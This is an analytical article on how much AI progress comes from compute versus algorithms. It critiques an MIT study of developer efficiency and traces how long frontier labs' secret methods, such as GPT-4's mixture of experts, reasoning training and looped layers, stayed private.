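The two changes that account for most of the progress Gundlach measures took very different amounts of compute to discover. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Those behind Chinchilla used about 1e23, or about 2,600 times as much. A scale-dependent advance can therefore be discovered with little compute if it already helps somewhat in small models, as the Transformer did.

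The compute used has been rising, though, by about 2.5x a year if innovations with negligible compute are left out. Seven innovations took more than 1e23 FLOP, and six of those date from October 2023 or later. The most compute, 3.85e23 FLOP, went to a method for training models to predict several tokens at once. A frontier company can afford that, since it is still less than 4% of a 1e25 FLOP training run, but a university usually can't.

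Barnett's catalogue covers only disclosed innovations, and he points out that proprietary ones could have different compute requirements. They might well need more compute, since outsiders are most likely to rediscover and publish ideas that need little. His figures also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of proving an idea at scale, which are among the things companies keep private. Industry produced 29 of the 36 innovations, so public methods have depended heavily on companies' willingness to publish. Growing secrecy could therefore slow public research as well as hide what companies have achieved.

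### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes tried to sort all the improvements in language models by kind. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate allows roughly 3x for mixture of experts, at most 1.5x for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for tricks they left out.

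He puts the rest into four groups. The first lets models handle much longer texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The second is better data and distillation. The third covers the ways engineers keep finding to run training faster on particular chips. The fourth includes changes such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which he doesn't think an efficiency multiplier describes well. One reader disagreed with him about this last group, because a small model with such training can match a larger one without it.

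Companies can gain only a limited amount by using more of their chips' theoretical speed. Published training runs achieved about 30% of that speed in 2019 and about 40% in 2024 and 2025. Much of the effort went into keeping that share from falling as clusters grew. A company with a secret way to reach 100% would train only 2.5 times as fast as one at 40% on the same chips, and it would not use fewer FLOP.

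Byrnes's total is far below the gain of at least 3,000x over seven years that he thinks Amodei's description implies. Three discoveries of 10x would alone make 1,000x. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, their utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and the company then restores it, someone inside may record a 1.5x multiplier though efficiency has only returned to its earlier level. Other readers replied that Amodei's 4x was an estimate of the current rate, and that the rate could have been lower before.

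Unpublished methods could also explain some of the difference. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, based his estimate on public work. A low total for public learning algorithms is no evidence that the total for private ones is also low.

### Measuring the hidden share directly

A better experiment would start with a proprietary model whose training compute is known. Using the best recipe and data that were public when the company began training, researchers would train a series of models up to the same compute budget. They would then find how much compute the public recipe needs to match the proprietary model's scores. If the company used 5e24 FLOP and the public recipe needed 1.5e25, the hidden multiplier would be 3x.

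That figure would combine unknown ideas, private data and better settings. To separate them, the researchers would need the company's data, or at least a model that the company had trained on public data. They would also have to be good at training large models, or they would attribute the effects of their own mistakes to the company's secrets. Few people outside the frontier companies could pay for such an experiment, and those companies seldom disclose the compute figure it depends on.

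The nearest available case is a pair of open-weight models, about which OpenAI disclosed more than usual. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, and the smaller one took a little over a tenth as many. An H100 can perform at most about 1e15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, training the larger model took about 3e24 FLOP. The total would be 1.5e24 at 20% and 3.8e24 at 50%.

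The 40% is questionable. The larger model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so 3e24 FLOP would be enough to train it on nearly 100 trillion tokens. OpenAI mentions only "trillions". Perhaps the dataset was that large, or the chips ran much more slowly than assumed, or the hours include reinforcement learning, in which much of the time goes to generating answers. Disclosed hours give a better estimate than benchmark scores do, but they still leave the compute uncertain by a factor of two or more.

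DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a natural model to compare with gpt-oss. It came out nearly two months later, and Scher's analysis used an estimate of 3.8e24 FLOP for it. DeepSeek has described its methods in detail, though it hasn't released everything needed to repeat them. The comparison would require giving both models the same tests with the same allowance for reasoning. OpenAI's capability results compare gpt-oss only with other OpenAI models, such as o3 and o4-mini, so they don't measure any lead over public methods. If the two models scored equally, the uncertainty in OpenAI's compute alone would allow a multiplier from 1x to 2.5x.

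The choice of test could produce an even larger error. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger gpt-oss model scored 92.5% and the smaller one 91.7% when both reasoned at length without tools. By that test, the smaller model is almost ten times as efficient, although the same company trained both with much the same methods. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model was ahead, 80.1% to 71.5%. The larger model's AIME score also depended on how much it reasoned, falling to 50.4% at the lowest setting.

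OpenAI did compare gpt-oss with other developers' open models in one area, biological risk. It fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible, using what it calls its "field-leading training stack". On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the tuned model's performance without such tuning. This is some evidence against a huge hidden advantage in post-training. But OpenAI had put its model at a disadvantage by filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data, and it had an interest in showing that the release added little risk.

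Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes the comparison harder to interpret. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with reinforcement-learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes the methods as "informed by" o3 and other frontier systems. Neither description settles whether gpt-oss was trained on those systems' answers. If it was, the 2.1 million hours leave out the compute used for those systems. The open model in the comparison may also have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the two errors would cancel only if both models had gained equally from distillation.

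The released weights show that OpenAI built gpt-oss mostly from published parts, including mixture of experts, rotary encoding, a variant of SwiGLU and an attention pattern it had used in GPT-3. OpenAI may have kept better designs for its closed models. But if gpt-oss has a hidden advantage over open models of similar compute, that advantage probably comes from the data and the training procedure, which the weights don't reveal.

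## How much developers differ in efficiency at the same compute

Showing whether one developer is consistently more efficient than the rest requires comparing more than two models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT looked for consistent differences between developers across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. If a developer's models keep scoring higher than their compute and release date predict, the developer presumably has better methods, data or engineers, an advantage the researchers call "secret sauce". A developer can gain this advantage through unpublished advances or by applying public methods well.

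The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and are adjusted for lucky guesses. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. Many of its entries are variants of one another, and 770 derive from 211 base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 separate pretraining runs. A variant has about the same compute as its base model but may score quite differently, and the analysis counts that as a difference in efficiency.

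### From test scores to compute factors

The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. Tenfold more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%, or 90% to 95%. The period effect covers progress common to all developers in each of the sample's three periods, which last nine months to a year. The developer effect is a company's advantage over a baseline group of small developers, and the model effect is whatever remains.

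Any of these effects converts into a compute factor M, the amount by which compute would have to rise to improve the score equally:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 converts to 10^0.357, or about 2.3x, and Microsoft's effect of 1.407 converts to about 60x. The table shows the converted effects for all ten developers, with 95% ranges based on their standard errors.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | 95% range |
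|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61x | 41x–92x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60x | 37x–99x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23x | 9x–57x |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13x | 0.2x–950x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10x | 0.2x–550x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9x | 0.2x–380x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7x | 2x–22x |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6x | 2x–19x |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5x | 1x–23x |
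| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3x | 0.6x–8x |

Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each influence explains. They added the influences to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit. In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. Differences between individual models account for the remaining 47%. Their headline figure for developer effects is 14 to 18%, but the estimate from one of the smaller samples is 34%.

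These percentages depend on which models are in the sample. The model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the model at the 5th, so compute was bound to explain a lot. In a sample of models that all used 1e25 FLOP, compute would explain nothing, even though using more would help just as much.

Shared progress between the first and last periods comes to 7.5x. All of it appears before the middle period, whose effect of 0.702 is slightly higher than the last period's 0.692. Either the mix of models on the leaderboard changed or the estimates are probably too imprecise to show the later progress, since it is hard to believe that the field's common methods stopped improving around the start of 2024.

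### The leading companies have the widest ranges

The data are consistent with OpenAI being anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain. The regression is therefore least informative about these three companies, which are the most likely to have important secrets.

Much of the uncertainty comes from comparing developers such as OpenAI with small developers, whose models used far less compute. The regression has to extend the effect of compute over several orders of magnitude, and its estimate of that effect, 0.789, has a standard error of 0.192. Over a gap of 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,000x, this alone would produce an error of 0.69, which matches OpenAI's whole standard error.

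The ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft are too narrow. Mertens and colleagues grouped models by developer when they calculated the standard errors, which largely leaves out the variation among a developer's own models if that developer has its own effect. The conversion in the table also treats 0.789 as exact.

A separate fit leaves out small developers and uses 61 models from major developers, all with above-median compute for that group. In this fit, tenfold more compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds. When the developer coefficients are converted to compute at that rate, OpenAI is an estimated 1.8x as efficient as Anthropic, 4x as efficient as Google and 31x as efficient as Meta, while xAI is 1.7x as efficient as OpenAI. The researchers don't give standard errors for these differences, so the small ones may be due to chance.

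Industry observers would be surprised to see xAI first. In Transformer's 2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University says xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result with Grok 4. According to the article, Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any other model without being markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. This judgment is hard to reconcile with the study's ranking, though both could be right because Grok 4 came out after the study's data ended.

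Estimates of shared progress also differ widely between the separate fits, at 51x for major developers' larger models and 1.7x for their smaller ones. The second estimate isn't significantly different from no progress. One possible reason for the gap is that newer methods help more at large scale. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the effect of compute had grown over time and found an increase from 0.642 to 0.802, which was not statistically significant. If real, the increase would still be large, since the advantage of newer methods would grow by about 1.8x with every tenfold increase in compute.

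### Microsoft, Nvidia and the compute of teacher models

Microsoft ranks high because of its small models. In the full sample it is nearly 6x as efficient as OpenAI, but among the larger models of major developers, OpenAI is 3.3x as efficient as Microsoft.

Microsoft's best-known models from this period are the Phi series, most of which have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Microsoft trained them partly on synthetic text written by OpenAI's larger models. The study counts only the compute used to train the small model, so anything Phi gained from these teacher models appears as Microsoft's own efficiency. Mertens and colleagues explicitly include teacher models in their definition of "secret sauce". That is reasonable for a study of what companies can achieve with a given training run, but it makes the 60x figure a poor estimate of how good Microsoft's training methods are.

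Nvidia's Minitron 4B is an even clearer case. To show how much less compute a fixed score now requires, the researchers compare it with Google's Flan-UL2. Flan-UL2 used about 1.3e23 FLOP and scored 16.6%, while Minitron 4B used about 2.5e21 and scored 18.0%. The researchers attribute this 50x reduction about equally to shared progress and secret sauce. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the original. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7e23 FLOP, so building Minitron 4B this way from scratch would take more compute than Google used for Flan-UL2.

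### The dispute over GPT-4.5's compute

The study concludes that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model in the sample. Its adjusted score was 84.6%, compared with 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period. The study attributes +2.9 of this 2.5 log-odds gain to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the change of developer and −1.3 to the models themselves. Compute alone would therefore explain more than the entire gain, and GPT-4.5 would have used it unusually inefficiently.

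OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. The study puts it at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4e27), based on outside guesses in the *Models Table*, a public list of language models. The table lists 5.4 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5, so the compute figure implies about 120 trillion training tokens.

Other estimates are much lower. Epoch AI inferred 6.4e25 FLOP from GPT-4.5's test scores, about a sixtieth of the study's figure. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the price of using language models, gives 3.8e26 FLOP, about a tenth of the study's figure.

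Hardware is a better check because it avoids the circularity of estimates from test scores. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the total was 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP. Reaching 4e27 with 100,000 chips at that speed would have taken more than three years. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that even a run of 1e27 would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that he didn't expect a new one of that size until 2027. The 4e27 figure is almost certainly too high, probably by a factor of between 7 and 32.

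Lowering it moves part of the improvement from compute to the model effect, if the equation's coefficients stay the same:

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Contribution of compute | Model effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4e27 FLOP, as in the study | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| 4e26 FLOP, a tenfold cut | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| 6.4e25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate from test scores | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but its share of the total gain falls from 117% to about 85% and then 60%. The published coefficients imply that GPT-4.5 is about a quarter as efficient as OpenAI's average model in the sample. With the tenfold cut in compute, it would be about 2.5x as efficient as that average, which fits better with OpenAI's claim of a tenfold gain over GPT-4. A full re-estimate would probably attribute some of this improvement to OpenAI's developer effect.

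The guesses in the *Models Table* come from Alan D. Thompson (2026), who is not the study's co-author of the same surname. Thompson estimates a model's size from its price, the hardware available, rumours, private conversations with companies, and its improvement on benchmarks. These benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, so using the estimates to explain MMLU-Pro scores is partly circular. Thompson warns that a figure of 2 trillion parameters could mean anything from 1 to 4 trillion. The token estimates start from the parameter count and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, so if the size estimate is double the true figure, the compute estimate could be four times too high.

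Thompson's main evidence of accuracy is Grok 3. Thompson estimated that it had 3 trillion parameters, and xAI's chief executive later confirmed that number. But the list on the public table's page gives Grok 3 928 billion parameters. If the study used the public figure, it overstated xAI's efficiency on that model by a factor of about three.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the check without guessed models

When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on guesses, the top model among the remaining 793 was DeepSeek-V3, with an adjusted score of 73.2%. They again found that compute contributed most to frontier progress, at +1.5. Shared progress contributed +0.7, the change of developer −0.3 and the models −0.7.

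Their table for this check contains an arithmetic error. It gives the total gain as +2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, although the two scores imply +1.8 and the four contributions add up to +1.2.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is a more serious problem. The study lists 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6e25, while *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* lists 3.3e24. DeepSeek disclosed enough to explain the difference. The model is a mixture of experts with about 685 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Multiplying 37 billion by the 14.8 trillion training tokens and then by six gives 3.3e24. Using all 685 billion gives 6.1e25, which matches the study's figure. The researchers evidently counted all the parameters for every token, which overstates the compute about 18-fold. GPT-4.5's figure may contain the same mistake, because the *Models Table* also lists total parameters.

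With the correct figure, DeepSeek-V3 used about 4x as much compute as Llama 2 70B, not 80x. At 0.789 per tenfold increase in compute, that explains +0.5 of the +1.8 gain, a little over a quarter. For this pair of models, then, the check meant to confirm that compute dominates is evidence against it. The exact share is uncertain because correcting all the mixture-of-experts models in the sample would also change the 0.789.

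The error may also explain why DeepSeek, a company known for training models cheaply, ranks last of the ten developers. Its true position depends on how many of its models in the sample are mixtures of experts.

Even a direct comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4.5 doesn't settle which company was more efficient. By the figures in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, GPT-4.5 used 115x as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Its higher score is worth about 8x as much compute at the full sample's rate, which leaves DeepSeek 15x ahead in efficiency. Using Epoch AI's estimate from test scores and the lower rate for large models instead puts OpenAI 1.6x ahead.

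### Lasting advantages and sudden ones

The regression estimates a single effect for each developer, averaged over all its models in the whole period. Suppose a developer releases six models. The first five are as efficient as those of the small developers, and the sixth uses a secret method that makes it 10x as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the average is a sixth of a tenfold gain, so the regression estimates a lasting advantage of about 1.5x. It attributes the other 6.8x to the sixth model alone and can't distinguish it from the effect of a lucky choice of settings or a specialised dataset.

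If two developers instead took turns being 10x ahead, each for half the period and with equally many models, their developer effects would be identical. Each would appear to have a steady 3.2x advantage, and the effects would not show the changes in leadership. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the model effects absorb any changes in a developer's efficiency. They had too few models per company to estimate those changes separately.

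Sudden private advances could therefore account for some of the 41x spread in efficiency between a developer's own models. But so could many other things, such as fine-tuning for particular subjects and small differences in testing. Developers supplied some of the scores. Raising a score from 50% to 55% looks like a 1.8x gain in efficiency, so minor changes in the test procedure can produce large apparent differences in efficiency.

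Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its competitors. Their main reason is that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000x, far more than any efficiency advantage they found. The growth is still large, between about 160x and 720x, with the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. But growth in compute over time doesn't determine who leads at a given moment. If two companies both train on 1e26 FLOP and one has methods 3x as efficient, all of the difference between their models comes from methods. At the study's rate, that 3x advantage would raise a score of 70% to 77%.

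### What reasoning models would change

When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had left out, including OpenAI's o1, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. The shares of variation in the full sample didn't change, but ten more models among 809 could have had little effect.

The omission matters because reasoning was probably the largest efficiency gain of the period. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the roughly tenfold saving in pretraining compute with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, a model with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would be equally good. That saving would exceed all the shared progress the MIT researchers measured, and OpenAI had the techniques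 first. According to Epoch AI, they are the main reason GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute.

No later study appears to have estimated developer effects with reasoning models included. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest in subject, but it covers only open models and doesn't separate developers. It divides each model's average accuracy on five benchmarks by the logarithm of the FLOP used. These scores rose over time and became more spread out in 2025, mainly because of specialised reasoning models. But the measure barely penalises extra compute. A model that uses ten times as much compute for the same accuracy, 1e14 FLOP instead of 1e13, scores only 7% lower.

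Mertens and colleagues published their dataset and code, so anyone could correct the data on open mixture-of-experts models and rerun the regression. Adding closed reasoning models would require figures for their reinforcement learning and for the compute they use while answering, and developers keep most of these figures private.

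## How long secret methods have stayed secret

A secret method gives a company an advantage only until its competitors have it too. Since 2023, three of OpenAI's secrets have come out: the design of GPT-4, the training behind its first reasoning model, and a change to the architecture of GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can mostly work out the dates, but none of the three has a single, obvious lifetime as a secret, because a company may use a method for months before it releases anything, and competitors may hear of the idea long before they can make it work.

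### GPT-4's mixture of experts

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without describing its architecture. According to later leaks, it was a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains several groups of parameters, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. A conventional, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every token.

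The idea was public. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) pointed out that it was nearly 30 years old and that Google had already used it in a language model. OpenAI kept secret that it had built its best model this way and that the design worked at that size.

GPT-4's design leaked in stages. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, outlined it in January 2023, seven weeks before the model's release. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin hinted at it on 19 June, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The next day George Hotz, who founded a self-driving start-up, said publicly that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala of Meta replied that he might have heard the same, and guessed that people passed such information around but "no one wants to say it out loud". So at least one person at a competitor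 probably knew before the public did.

On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave a much fuller account in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because others could copy it. They reported that GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two in use at a time. Both leaks imply a total of about 1.8 trillion parameters, but they differ on how OpenAI divided these among experts, and OpenAI confirmed neither account.

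In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), it beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no new routing idea in Mixtral, but credits it with showing that an ordinary mixture of experts could go from pretraining to practical use as an open model.

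Mixtral came out about nine months after GPT-4. But OpenAI had finished training its model 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, so Mixtral came out about 16 months after the end of that training. Counting from the end of training, OpenAI's use of the method stayed secret for less than six months if Patel's outline ended the secret, and for more than ten months if Hotz's statement did.

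Even then, having the method didn't give Mistral a model as good as GPT-4. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, no open model matched GPT-4o, a later and cheaper version, until DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, had come fairly close five months earlier. Having a competitor's secret method is therefore not always enough to match its model, or always necessary to come close.

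### Reasoning training, from Q* to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's next big secret was how to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. The company found that scores kept rising as it used more compute for this training and as it let the finished model think for longer.

Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising internal project called Q*, and in July 2024 that it was working on reasoning under the name Strawberry. Other clues, according to Cloutier and colleagues, were OpenAI's published paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing systems that plan ahead. They write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more compute when a model answers a question.

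OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. DeepSeek published the weights and described the training, so anyone could study a working version. R1 scored 12 points below o1 on the 100-point scale that Cloutier and colleagues used. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

Anthropic may have rebuilt the method much faster. Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that the company did so within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and found this believable. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, dating the spread of the method by product releases would overestimate how long Anthropic took by a factor of about ten.

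The release date of o1 may also be the wrong starting point. Ho thinks OpenAI had probably finished developing it some time before. R1 came out about 14 months after the first Reuters report, and OpenAI's researchers must have had the method, or a promising early version, before Reuters heard of it.

Epoch AI judged reasoning models to be as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. The size of the advance probably shortened the time it stayed secret, because every competitor could see from o1's scores that the method was worth copying immediately. An unpublished 1.2x gain in pretraining efficiency would not have alerted them in this way.

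### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times. *LoopCD* (2026) describes such a model with four numbers: p layers before the loop, k layers inside it, d passes through the loop and l layers after it. The model stores p + k + l layers but computes p + kd + l. Huginn, a research model from 2025, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after. With 32 passes, it stores 8 layers and computes 132.

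Looping saves memory because the model reuses the same parameters, but each pass through the looped layers takes as much calculation as the same number of new layers would.

Researchers had published the idea of reusing layers long before Astra. The Universal Transformer did this in 2018, and Google's Mixture-of-Recursions added a router that gives difficult tokens more passes. About two months before the news about Astra, the technical writer Sebastian Raschka described Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight looped Transformer trained from scratch on 28 trillion tokens. It runs its stack of 22 layers twice. Its developers found that more than two passes brought hardly any benefit and made training much slower.

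The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed to outsiders that OpenAI used the idea. The article appeared on the evening of 1 September 2026, according to *Astra*, a blog post by the software developer Manton Reece (2026). OpenAI released the model two days later, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Safety researchers objected that looping moves reasoning into internal calculations that people can't read, and OpenAI answered that it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

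Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would share more about the architecture later. After the release, Pachocki added that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If the leaked figure of 120 layers for GPT-4 is right, Astra's computation is fewer than about 240 layers deep. That rules out anything like Huginn's 32 passes through a large part of the model, but it doesn't show which layers OpenAI loops, how it trained them or how much it gained.

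Open models with loops soon followed. The Chinese company SenseTime released the weights of Loop-9B on 17 November, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026). Six days later another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.4, a flagship model with 750 billion parameters that runs a block of its layers twice. Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) presented GLM-5.4 as part of a wave that Astra had started.

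The dates don't establish that Z.ai copied OpenAI. Only 81 days separate the two models, and Ho estimates that a new training run alone might take three months. Z.ai could have started earlier, based on the public papers. It could also have added the loop to an existing model, since *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how to convert an ordinary pretrained model into a looped one.

It's also unclear how valuable the secret was. *Closing the Loop* reports that a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary model of the same size on all 12 benchmarks tested. It came close to an ordinary model of 3.9 billion parameters that used the same compute per answer, but it took 1.4 times as much compute to train. Looping was therefore a loss in training compute in that comparison, with a multiplier of at most 0.7x. Bai (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, reports that a looped design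 needed 1.7x fewer training tokens than an ordinary model at 700 million parameters. Its compute multiplier is below 1.7x, because the loops add computation for each token.

Z.ai says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, found no benchmark scores for it in the announcement. Raschka calls looping a tiny tweak and doubts that it explains Astra's quality. OpenAI may have found that looping helps more in very large models, or it may have wanted a model that takes less memory to run. Either way, the press revealed the idea, but how well it works at scale remained private.

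### How methods get out

Employees take what they know to their next job. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's work on Gemini, moved to OpenAI.

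DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios suggest that Anthropic learns more from its competitors' former staff than its competitors learn from Anthropic's. They don't measure how many secrets left each company, since a low ratio can also mean that a company is hiring few people. Zeki's founder noted that DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter rules on publishing. If those rules drove researchers away, they kept some methods out of print but sent people who knew them to DeepMind's competitors.

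A company can slow the spread of its methods with non-compete agreements. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes terms that kept some DeepMind staff from joining a competitor for months, and some senior researchers for a year, while the company kept paying them. British courts can enforce such terms if they are reasonable, but California courts don't, and since 2023 the state's ban has extended to agreements signed elsewhere.

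Much of a researcher's knowledge goes out of date during a year's wait before joining a competitor. If methods improve by 4x a year, as Amodei guessed, a researcher who leaves knowing all of a company's methods will know methods that are 4x behind its current ones after the wait. But a discovery that no competitor has made by then can still be as useful to the new employer as it would have been a year earlier.

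Secrets that are easy to put into words leak to the press more readily. The GPT-4 leak gave the number of layers and experts, but much of its material on the training data was speculation about Twitter, Reddit and textbooks. One sentence is enough to report that Astra loops its layers, but not to leak a carefully filtered dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Even a list of the dataset's sources would leave out most of the work of building it.

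Competitors can also infer a method from how a product behaves. Patel and Wong explained why GPT-4 could not be a dense model if it had more than a trillion parameters. To write each token, a dense model has to read every parameter from memory. At two bytes per parameter and 33 tokens a second, a trillion parameters would mean reading about 67 terabytes a second, but a server with eight H100 chips can read only about 27. GPT-4 wrote at human reading speed on older chips and at a low price, so it must have used only some of its parameters for each token.

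Distillation spreads the benefit of a secret method without revealing the method. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. By Ho's rough estimate, MiniMax's exchanges with Claude could have given it 100 billion tokens. That would be plenty, since DeepSeek used about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%.

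A company can make distillation harder by withholding its best model or by hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and showed users only summaries. Ho also doubts that distillation alone can produce a model that reasons well on many kinds of task. Followers probably still have to set up their own reinforcement learning, and a leader may have secrets about that stage that no collection of its model's answers would reveal.

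Independent rediscovery is the hardest route to block, because competitors need only know that something is possible. In Ho's best example, DeepMind announced in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but at first disclosed only the outline of its design. A small academic team knew that the system used attention and made its predictions end to end, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. The two groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021.

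Knowing that a method works also helps competitors avoid expensive dead ends. Patel told Semafor that failures are among the most expensive parts of building a model, and that many of OpenAI's and Google's failures were already public. But followers still have to work out a lot themselves. Ho notes that MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do that if they could copy finished recipes.

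### The gap between closed and open models

Case histories cover only a few methods. The gap between closed and open-weight models is a broader measure, because it records how long open developers take to match the best closed models by any means. Epoch AI has published several estimates:

| Date | Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months, or about 7 points |
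| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's October 2025 and May 2026 figures use the same general index, so they are comparable, and the gap changed by only a month between them. The two later figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, come from specialised tests, so they don't establish that the overall gap has nearly doubled since May.

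In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. Public benchmarks therefore understate the gap, probably because developers of open models train more for public tests, either deliberately or through data that contains the questions.

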